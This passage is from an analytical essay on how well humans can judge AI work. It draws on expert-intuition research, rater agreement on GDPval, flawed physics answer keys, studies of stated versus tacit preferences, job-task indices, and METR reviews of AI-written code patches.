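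Of the five tools, the three whose labels rested entirely on expert opinion went forward anyway. The managers wanted the brain tumour and bone age tools because existing methods were so poor. They tolerated mistakes from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. They couldn't establish how accurate these tools were, but they could work out the consequences of an error. The two breast cancer tools stalled, partly because a proper evaluation would have needed biopsies or long follow-up. Doctors mainly biopsy lesions that somebody already found suspicious, so biopsies also provide little information about the cancers everyone missed.

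When nobody can settle whether a diagnosis was right, radiologists who are sued can defend themselves by showing that they followed the profession's standards, which is a check on procedure. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts remain the final arbiters wherever knowledge is very uncertain. That keeps the experts' know-how in use but does not make their judgments accurate, and the managers had just found out that they did not know how accurate the experts were.

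### When an expert's verdict deserves trust

Psychologists have a fairly good account of which experts to believe. It comes from Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied experts who get things right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found few.

They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that actually go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise depends on immediate, accurate feedback about a predictable task. A burning building meets the first condition because there are probably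 early signs that it will collapse. The price of a single share doesn't, since any public information that predicted it would already have changed the price.

Neither condition requires that experts can explain their judgments. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not tell researchers how they did it. The researchers then drew out a range of cues by questioning them closely about particular incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

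Suppose an AI had declared one of these babies healthy and a nurse had overruled it without giving a reason. The nurse's verdict would have deserved a lot of weight, even though no manual for it existed. This is good evidence against the codifiability hypothesis, though Kahneman and Klein give no error rates for the nurses. The nurses soon learned from a blood test whether they had been right, whereas bone age assessment has a written guide but no such test to check the answer against.

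The nurses could judge well while their knowledge was still tacit. Researchers later wrote down the cues, confirmed them at a second hospital and built a training programme around them.

People can also recognise a good answer they could not have produced, even without a written rule for judging it. Few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. Other chess grandmasters could see the merit of an idea from Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov once someone explained it. Checking an answer can therefore be easier than producing one outside sudoku and formal proofs too.

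James Shanteau's 1992 review, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform:

| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance | Some of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

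Codifiability doesn't explain these lists very well. Accountants have detailed written rules and do well, but court judges also have written rules and do badly, and livestock judges do well while relying heavily on a practised eye. Predictable outcomes and good feedback explain the lists better. Admissions officers, like funding agencies, get feedback years late and none on the applicants they rejected. The lists are only rough evidence, because Shanteau did not score the professions for codifiability. Researchers also often identify experts by asking their peers, which would make a profession look better than it is if its members share a mistake.

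Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined such patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

Most professionals are skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A strong general reputation is therefore weak evidence that someone can oversee a particular task. Their confidence is also weak evidence, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person having them.

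Experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, evidently because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Codifying a judgement can thus make it more accurate without adding any information the clinician lacked.

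### What agreement between experts implies

If there is no independent fact to check against, researchers usually measure how often experts agree. Agreement puts some limits on accuracy. Suppose two experts give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides a real figure for this formula. Its 1,320 tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, from lawyers to industrial engineers. Experts compared an AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, which the paper rounds to 71%. Putting 70.8% into the formula gives *p* = (1 + √0.416) / 2, or about 82%.

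An expert who is right 82% of the time is a blunt instrument for measuring a better AI. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the expert marks it right with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), because two mistakes also produce a match. AIs that are right 90% and 95% of the time then score about 76% and 79%:

| AI's true accuracy | Score from one expert | Score from the majority of three experts |
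| --- | --- | --- |
| 82% (as good as an expert) | 70.8% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 82.2% | 91.7% |

The second AI makes half as many mistakes as the first, but one expert's grades show a gap of only three points. Each AI would need to do about 210 cases with a perfect grader, or about 1,300 with this expert, for the expected gap to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Adding graders helps, and GDPval used three for each piece of work.

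All of these figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose 10% of cases contain a trap that fools every expert in the same way, and errors in the rest are independent. Experts who are right only about 72% of the time would then produce the same 70.8% agreement. Scored against their answers, a perfect AI would also get 72%, while an AI that fell into every trap but was otherwise perfect would get 82%, so the experts would prefer the worse AI. A larger panel would not help, because all its members would fall into the same traps. The agreement rate is also consistent with experts who are usually wrong, because the equation has a second solution in which each is right 18% of the time.

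There may also be no correct answer. Suppose that for any two slide decks, 82% of the profession would prefer one and 18% the other. Two members picked at random would agree about 71% of the time, even though neither made a mistake. The 82% would then measure how many professionals share a preference, and it would make no sense to say that an AI is right 90% of the time. One could still ask how often professionals would choose the AI's work.

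The disagreement among GDPval's graders probably reflects both error and taste. They considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. They could also declare a tie, and the researchers counted a tie against a win as half an agreement, so the yes-or-no arithmetic is only approximate. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated the AI's work better in 23% of their ratings, but most often rated it acceptable but not as good. A lot of the disagreement is therefore about which of two usable documents is better, and an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept one of them may well do better than 82%.

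Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, and experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Even with clear instructions, experts evidently did not agree closely about quality. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so experts are likely to disagree more as AI improves.

GDPval also has an automated grader based on GPT-5, though its results measure AI grading rather than human oversight. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If its errors are independent of theirs, the formula implies that it is right about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for the experts. It agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

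### When the answer key is wrong

Ground truth seems far more stable in theoretical physics, because a well-posed calculation has one right answer regardless of what anyone thinks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right.

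Astra's first score was lower because the researchers initially thought it had made several more errors. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The answer key was a set of expert judgments about the formal ground truth, though it had looked like the ground truth itself.

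Other physics tests have had the same problem on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists audited 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from wrong answer keys, flawed questions or faulty grading. In one problem about the tension *T* in a rope around some balls of weight *P*, the model answered *T* = *P*/(3√6). The answer key gave √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

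On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the correction, but the corrected version keeps only 116 of the 202 questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so nearly all of the rise comes from removing questions. The rise on a condensed matter theory benchmark, from 61% to 87%, is more convincing because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them.

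Audits like these also tend to favour the AI, because people recheck the answer key mainly where the AI disagrees with it. If a physicist and an AI both rely on the same faulty formula from a published paper, their answers match and nobody rechecks the key.

Errors in an answer key matter more as AI improves. Suppose a key is wrong on 4% of questions, an AI is wrong on 2%, and the errors are independent. About two thirds of their disagreements then come from errors in the key, so most of the answers an overseer rejects by trusting the key will be correct. A disagreement with a strong AI is a good reason to check the key before penalising the AI.

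In physics, that check can settle the matter. The experts redid their calculations and accepted that they had been wrong, whereas the radiologists who disagreed about a child's bone age had nothing to recalculate. The main benefit of a stable ground truth is that people can find and correct their own mistakes, even if their first verdicts are no more accurate than anyone else's.

### Truth that arrives late

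Some verdicts can't be checked today but will be easy to check later. If an AI predicts in January that a competitor will cut its prices by June, anyone can look up the answer in July. As with a proof, this check works even if nobody can write down how to produce a good forecast.

One resolved forecast is weak evidence, though. An adviser who gives an event a 70% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Suppose one adviser's yes-or-no forecasts are right 70% of the time and another's 60%. Each would have to make about 170 forecasts, or 17 years' worth at ten a year, before the expected gap between them would be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

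AI makes this easier, because a developer can have a model answer thousands of short-range questions and score them all within months. But the results may not carry over to long-range questions. Kahneman and Klein describe financial professionals and intelligence analysts who get good feedback on short-term judgements and then feel just as confident about long-term ones, for which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. An AI with an excellent record of predicting next month's sales could have the same weakness, and its overseers would not find out for years.

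Strategy advice is harder still. Suppose an AI recommends that a bakery open a second shop and predicts sales of $400,000 in the first year. The owner can check the prediction after a year, but even if the shop does well, they won't know whether a delivery service would have been a better use of the money, because the bakery tried only one of the two. A chain with 200 bakeries could try each plan in a random half of them and compare the results. The owner of a single bakery has to rely on someone's judgement of the reasoning, both before and after the decision.

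## Measurements across fields and occupations

A task can have explicit procedures, checkable outputs or stable ground truth without having all three. Formal proofs and children's X-rays are opposite examples of this. The codifiability hypothesis could still be a useful rule of thumb if the three usually occur together. Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how often they do, though none of them tests how accurately people judge an AI's work.

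### Predicting what people chose

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They asked how much of people's preference for some texts over others can be put into a written criterion, and how much of that part a program can check.

One dataset contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. It also includes 317 million judgements of these texts that people had already made for their own reasons, such as merging a piece of code, accepting a paper or upvoting a joke. About 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, and the rest come from vote and engagement totals.

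The dataset has 42 tasks. In each one, a model has to tell the texts people chose from the texts they passed over. Spangher and colleagues compared three models:

- **Programs only.** This model sees the results of automatic checks. For a proposed change to a software project, one check counts the failing tests that the change fixes.
- **Programs and written criteria.** This model also sees scores on criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". A language model reads each text and gives the scores.
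- **The trained model.** This is a language model trained on the texts themselves and on people's choices, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

Each model gets an AUC, this time for ranking chosen texts above rejected ones. The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding written criteria to the programs. The articulability gap is the further improvement from using the trained model. Guessing scores 0.5, so the researchers express each result as a share of what the trained model achieves above that:

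share = (model's AUC − 0.5) / (trained model's AUC − 0.5)

On upvotes for stories from a Reddit writing forum, programs alone score 0.609, programs and written criteria together score 0.665, and the trained model scores 0.792. Programs alone therefore account for 37% of the trained model's score above 0.5 (0.109 / 0.292). Adding written criteria raises the share to 57% (0.165 / 0.292), and the remaining 43% is the articulability gap.

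The medians below are calculated from the 28 tasks that have all the necessary scores. A task counts as 100% if the criteria did at least as well as the trained model.

| Field | Tasks | Programs only | Programs and written criteria | Range of the latter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 5 | 61% | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 68% | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 55% | 88% | 68–95% |
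| Law and policy | 2 | 65% | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 30% | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 38% | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academia | 3 | 36% (two tasks) | 61% | 58–64% |

Apart from humour, the fields fall in roughly the order the codifiability hypothesis predicts. But tasks within a field often differ more than the fields do. In coding, written criteria capture 92% of what predicts which answer to a question wins a bounty, but only 72% of what predicts whether a project accepts a proposed change.

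The 27% figure for fiction is a good reason not to read the gaps too literally. It comes from moderators' decisions to remove posts in four Reddit communities, which the researchers first analysed together. In that analysis, the written criteria scored 0.606 and the trained model 0.889. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the scores ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. Much of what had looked impossible to put into words was disagreement between communities about which of the written criteria matter. A newcomer with one community's rulebook might moderate that community quite well.

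### Weak programs and good jokes

In mathematics, the checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, scoring at most 0.55. The written criteria, which included a "brief, inevitable, clear argument", scored about 0.65.

This doesn't show that proof checkers are useless or that people don't care whether an answer is correct. If most of the answers to a question are correct, correctness can't explain why the asker preferred one of them. The checks were also fairly crude. A language model wrote small programs that look for signs of quality in the raw text, which is very different from checking a formal proof in Lean.

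The programs can be crude. The one for "classical plot structure and causality" in fiction gives 40% of the marks for length, 30% for the number of paragraphs, and 30% for whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" stay common after the opening third. A 2,000-word shopping list with plenty of blank lines would score about 0.94 out of 1. The figures for programs are therefore weak evidence of what a carefully built verifier could do.

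Humour is the exception to the general pattern because it is easy to articulate but hard to check. In the median humour task, programs capture 30% of everything the trained model can predict, and 34% of the part that written criteria can predict. The paper gives each figure, in different places, as the share of humour that programs can check. Individual tasks range from 19% for moderators' removals in five Reddit communities to 77% for a newspaper humour contest.

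The finding that people can explain jokes is also weaker than it sounds. The strongest written criterion for predicting a joke's upvotes was "virality/shareability", which nearly restates the outcome being predicted. A language model trained on a lot of internet text may be able to score virality, but a human reviewer might find that no easier than guessing the upvotes. In this study, "articulable" means that a language model can apply the criterion, so the finding is about AI grading.

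### A correlation that mostly follows from the definitions

Across the 28 tasks, the share that programs capture has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the share that programs and written criteria capture. This looks like good evidence that machines can check the work that people can describe.

However, the second share includes the first, so they would be correlated even if describing and checking were unrelated. If the programs' share of each task were a random number between 0 and 100%, and written criteria captured a random fraction of the rest, the rank correlation between the two shares would be about 0.67.

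Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. On an earlier set of 23 tasks, the correlation was 0.84. When they shuffled the contribution of the written criteria between tasks, it averaged 0.67, lower than the original figure, so there seemed to be some real relationship. With five more tasks, the correlation fell to 0.63, and they report no new shuffled baseline for the larger set.

The study also made a fairer comparison, between how much of the preference on a task can be articulated and what fraction of that articulable part programs can check. The correlation was 0.23 and was not statistically significant. Leaving out the coding tasks reduced it to 0.07, and leaving out humour raised it to 0.37. These results are compatible with a moderate relationship or with none.

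### Whether more judges make a standard harder to state

The articulability gap tends to be larger when more people take part in the judgement (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. If they are right, a book prize with three judges should be easier to oversee with a rubric than a bestseller list.

The evidence for this is weak. According to the paper's appendix, the number of judges mostly reflects whether the decision came from a single gatekeeper, a panel of experts or a crowd. Crowds differ from panels in many other ways. For example, panels often have to defend their choices, which gives them a reason to choose on grounds they can state. In academia, where the three kinds of decision concern similar texts, the difference is small. Written criteria capture 64% of what predicts which papers a conference singles out, 61%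 of what predicts acceptance and 58% of what predicts citations.

Two other properties of the tasks correlated more strongly with the gap. It was smaller where decision-makers get quick, unambiguous feedback (correlation −0.69) and where there is a formal test of correctness (−0.60). The first result fits Kahneman and Klein's account of when to trust an expert. But the researchers assigned these properties by hand after seeing the gaps, and they tried around forty explanations, so some were bound to look good by chance.

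### Choosing by the criteria

An articulability gap matters more if it changes which text is chosen. To test whether it does, Spangher and colleagues took sets of competing texts, such as the answers to one question, and picked the best text in each set twice, once using the written criteria and once using the trained model. They define selection regret as the difference in how often the two picks match the choice people actually made.

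| Task | Extra matches for the trained model, per 100 sets | When the picks differ, odds that the winner is the trained model's rather than the criteria's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly cited papers | 17 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Accepted papers | 11 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers singled out by a conference | 7 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |

The trained model did better on 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed this comparison. A small articulability gap did not guarantee a small loss. The gap is smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for mathematics votes, but relying on the written criteria produced about 7 fewer matches per 100 sets for accepted answers and only 1 fewer for votes. When the candidates are close, a slightly worse grader can often pick the wrong one.

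The researchers then had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt under a range of instructions, and added some responses written by people. On average, the response that the trained model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by the written criteria. The response that the written criteria ranked highest was only at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking.

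For a prompt about a necromancer, the piece that ranked first by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, which scored full marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The trained model ranked a first-person monologue first, which scored full marks for voice but zero for escalation and payoff. The monologue ranked about 10th out of 22 by the criteria, and the model ranked the scene about 10th.

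Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and argue that the more developers emphasise stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference they lose. That is plausible, but the experiment falls far short of showing it. The researchers didn't ask people which of the generated texts they preferred, so the texts the trained model scored highest may not have been better. The researchers also didn't train an AI on either set of scores, so they didn't see whether its writing would drift.

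### How much of the gap is real

One objection is that the researchers may have missed some good criteria. To estimate how much the missing ones are worth, they borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If a new search keeps finding unrecorded species, there are probably many more to find.

They searched for criteria in rounds. If the last round raised the AUC by *G*, and a fraction *μ* of the criteria it proposed were new, they estimate that the undiscovered criteria are worth at most

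*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

For example, if the last round added 0.01 and 60% of its proposals were new, the bound is 0.01 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.015. The bound assumes that searches find the more valuable criteria first, so a rare but very useful criterion could make it invalid.

For story upvotes, the search seems to have been thorough. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected ceiling is 0.668. The results for several other tasks are much less settled:

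| Task | Articulability gap | Most that undiscovered criteria might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers singled out by a conference | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Joke tweets picked by a comedy show's staff | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Press releases picked up by news outlets | 0.025 | 0.130 |

In all three, undiscovered criteria could account for the whole gap. The researchers ran full searches on only twelve tasks, and more searching can raise scores substantially. For the joke tweets, the first set of criteria scored 0.529, barely above guessing, and four more rounds raised the score to 0.703. This supports Cowan and colleagues' suspicion that people call knowledge tacit when nobody has tried very hard to write it down.

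The trained model might also gain an unfair advantage from cues unrelated to quality. If people post more good stories on Sundays, it could learn to recognise Sunday's stories. The researchers looked for such cues by scrambling the text, comparing texts that share a suspected cue, and having a language model review each feature. In a test, the method found every false cue they had planted, such as a footnote mark added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others.

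Removing such cues lowered the trained model's score for story upvotes from 0.79 towards an estimated floor of 0.73. If the written criteria still scored 0.668, the articulability gap would shrink from 43% to about 27% of what the trained model can predict. For acceptance at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the correction eliminated the trained model's advantage, and the researchers don't treat that gap as established. These corrections may remove too much, because length can be part of what makes a story better. Even so, the evidence for a large gap in academia is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

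Some of the gap may also reflect knowledge of the field rather than taste. For citations, adding information about how similar papers had fared to the written criteria closed 46% of the gap on its own. The same kind of information did not help with joke upvotes. A reviewer who knows what a field has recently rewarded may have much of what the criteria lack, without any special feel for quality.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gaps are tacit knowledge. They argue only by elimination, showing that better prompts, stronger AI judges and other ways of combining the criteria do not close the gaps. They also note that no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. A good editor might have stated a criterion that the automatic searches missed.

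### Preference is not accuracy

This study measures how well AI models can learn to predict people's preferences, which bears on training, and how well an AI can grade texts using written criteria. It doesn't measure how well humans can oversee AI, so even a perfect version of it would leave the codifiability hypothesis largely untested. Its human judgements also record which texts people liked or selected, which can differ from which texts are correct.

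The study has evidence about human judges only for peer review. Papers submitted to ICLR had about four reviews each, so the researchers could randomly split each paper's reviewers into two halves. The average recommendation of one half predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the trained model. So reviewers' opinions contain a lot of information that the model couldn't get from the text, even in a field where written criteria do badly. But the recommendations help determine the decision, so the AUC overstates their accuracy, and the decision itself may have been wrong.

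A direct test would give people AI-written work of known quality from many fields and measure how often they judge it correctly. The preference data can't replace that test, but they can help in choosing which fields to compare. For example, jokes and published papers differ greatly in how much of the preference people can state, so comparing oversight accuracy on the two would be informative.

### Scoring 17,951 job tasks

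The preference study covers only texts. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) cover the whole US economy, but they instead assess how easily developers could train an AI to do each task by reinforcement learning. They used 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decided whether a task needs a physical body. About 44% of the tasks did and got a score of zero. The model scored the other tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

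| Dimension | What a score of 10 means | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
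| Feedback | Performance signals are immediate and detailed | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The AI can work through text, code or other machine interfaces | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The output can be graded without seeing the process | 6.6 |

The index rescales the average of the eight scores, *S*, to run from 0 to 100:

index = (*S* − 1) / 9 × 100

If calculating a payslip scored 9, 9, 8, 7, 8, 9, 8 and 9, the average would be 8.375 and the index about 82. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll and timekeeping clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Dishwashers and stonemasons are among the 47 occupations that score zero.

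The top jobs on this list are consistent with the codifiability hypothesis, because they consist largely of applying written rules and producing results that someone can check. But none of the eight dimensions measures whether a newcomer could learn the task from a manual. Low variability and good observability come closest. Having something to inspect is also more common than having a reliable way to check it, since tangibility averages 6.6 and verification only 5.2. A strategy memo, for example, is tangible but hard to verify.

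The index is also a weak indicator of how useful AI already is. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared it with an older measure based on people's ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two are strongly correlated across all occupations (0.85), but mostly because physical work scores low on both. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation is −0.10.

### One factor or one scorer

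The eight dimensions were closely related, except for tool access, which was mostly unrelated to the others. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between tasks. The best combination explained 69% of the variation across the 10,045 non-physical tasks, compared with about 12.5% if the dimensions were unrelated.

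Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that the features of codifiable work occur together. A task that is easy to verify would usually also be simple and repetitive and give quick feedback, so one number would describe it fairly well.

The eight scores may not be independent, because the same model gave them all in a single response. Before scoring, it had to reason about the task as a whole and predict which dimension would be the main obstacle. Every scale ran from "RL infeasible" to "ideal for RL", so a model that had decided a task was unsuitable for training could easily have given it low scores on all eight. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and have known for a century that human raters are prone to it.

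AI raters have this problem too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays. When a model gave several scores in one response, a common impression influenced them all, and asking for each score separately halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a grading system that assesses one criterion at a time to limit the same effect.

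However, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that AI raters had a larger halo effect than trained people. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, and much more sharply than crowd workers.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also had two other models score the tasks, and the resulting occupation scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.97. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but a halo effect is still possible because all three models followed the same instructions and could have formed the same overall impressions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to cluster on subjective criteria, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

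As a rough calculation, if separate scoring halved every correlation between the dimensions, the best combination would explain 41% of the variation rather than 69%. Halving is probably too large a correction, because some of the clustering must be real. For example, a task with a deterministic check can give faster feedback than one that needs a panel of experts. Even 41% would be far more than 12.5%, so the features probably do cluster, though less tightly than the published figure suggests.

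The researchers could easily test this by asking about each dimension in a separate request, ideally without mentioning reinforcement learning. Human ratings would also help, since Kogut and Zander's engineers distinguished codifiability from teachability.

### Doing the work and judging it

Both studies treat a task as something a worker produces, but many jobs consist of judging what others have produced. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separated producing from judging by having a language model score 19,265 O*NET task statements from 0 to 100, with high scores for execution, such as writing code or entering data, and low scores for evaluation, such as auditing, diagnosing and approving.

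The division between execution and evaluation only partly matches the division between codified and tacit work. Gan compared the execution scores with a standard measure of how routine an occupation is (how repetitive, codifiable and rule-bound). Among white-collar occupations the correlation was 0.43, so routineness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in execution scores.

The exceptions include accountants, proofreaders, underwriters and sports officials, who do relatively routine evaluation, and oral surgeons, floral designers and mathematicians, who do relatively non-routine execution. If an AI takes over a floral designer's work, the person checking it has to make judgements that are as hard to write down as the design itself, whereas someone checking an AI proofreader can compare each correction with a style guide.

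Gan also had a model score whether current AI could do each task to a professional standard. In white-collar occupations, these scores were essentially unrelated to routineness (correlation −0.07). If that is right, AI is now about as capable at loosely codified office work as at highly codified work, and people will have to oversee a lot of both.

Unlike the training index, the execution scores have a human benchmark. Four people independently scored 200 of the statements. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average, and predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did. But the people differed from one another by 24 points on average, which suggests that people can interpret even a short task description very differently. Researchers measuring codifiability itself would probably face the same difficulty.

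### How closely the features travel

A correlation is easier to interpret as a bet. Suppose someone picks two tasks at random and, knowing only which of them ranks higher on one feature, guesses that it also ranks higher on another. If the features follow the usual bell-shaped distributions, the correlations in the three studies imply these chances of being right:

| Features | Correlation | Chance that the guess is right |
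| --- | --- | --- |
| Routineness and AI capability | −0.07 | 48% |
| How much people can state, and what fraction of that programs can check | 0.23 | 58% |
| Routineness and execution | 0.43 | 64% |
| Two typical dimensions of the training index | 0.59 | 70% |

The first and third rows compare occupations rather than tasks. The 0.59 is an average implied by a reliability statistic for the training index, and a halo effect would inflate it. Even at the most favourable figure, someone predicting one feature from another would be wrong three times in ten. Predictions are much more reliable at the extremes, so anyone who thinks mainly of examples like payroll and choosing research proposals will overestimate how tightly the features are linked.

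The link between these features and human accuracy could be even weaker. Spangher and colleagues mention earlier research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

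## Codified and uncodified tasks within one field: software and research

Food-safety inspectors and novelists differ in how much of their work a manual can cover, but also in their training, deadlines, readers and uses of AI. If people were better at judging an AI's food inspections than its fiction, codifiability would be only one of many possible explanations.

Comparing tasks within one field is fairer than comparing them across fields. Software and AI research both suit this because each includes some work that a program can score and some that an experienced person has to judge. In software, the same piece of code often has to pass both kinds of evaluation.

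### Code that works but nobody would merge

Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. They want the code to work, and they want the next person to be able to read it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these two standards in *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real requests for fixes or features from two large, mature projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The people who originally did the work took 1.3 hours on average and wrote tests that the agent never saw. The agent's code passed all the tests for a request 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

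METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 requests. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge without changes. The reviewers estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time the whole job originally took.

One request was for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function did the same thing as the human's and passed all 26 tests. But it was wordier, counted characters itself although the project already had a function for that, and ran redundant checks on its inputs. It also had formatting problems and lacked proper tests and documentation.

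Another request was for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, but the human's didn't. The request did not specify which was right, and no test covered the difference. The two versions also treated gaps in the list differently, and the METR reviewer could not tell which behaviour was correct.

This study was small and tested a model that is now old. The reviewers were METR researchers who compared the agent's code with the human version, and the projects' own maintainers might have been more lenient.

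### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had software maintainers review AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes, also called patches. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions with automatic tests. Four active maintainers from three of its 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

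METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68 to adjust for this strictness.

The average gaps METR reports imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected around two in five of the patches that passed. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

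The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the share of test-passing AI patches that maintainers reject between 28% and 52%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at the low end, and METR found it in all three projects.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those problems. METR had not picked the 31 at random, and people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests. Still, a failed test seems to give an overseer strong evidence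 that a patch is bad, while a passed test gives much weaker evidence that it is good.

The study mostly measures how well tests predict a maintainer's verdict. Its only direct evidence about the accuracy of human oversight is that maintainers accepted 68% of the patches that had already been merged. If an earlier merge proves that a patch was good, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of the good patches.

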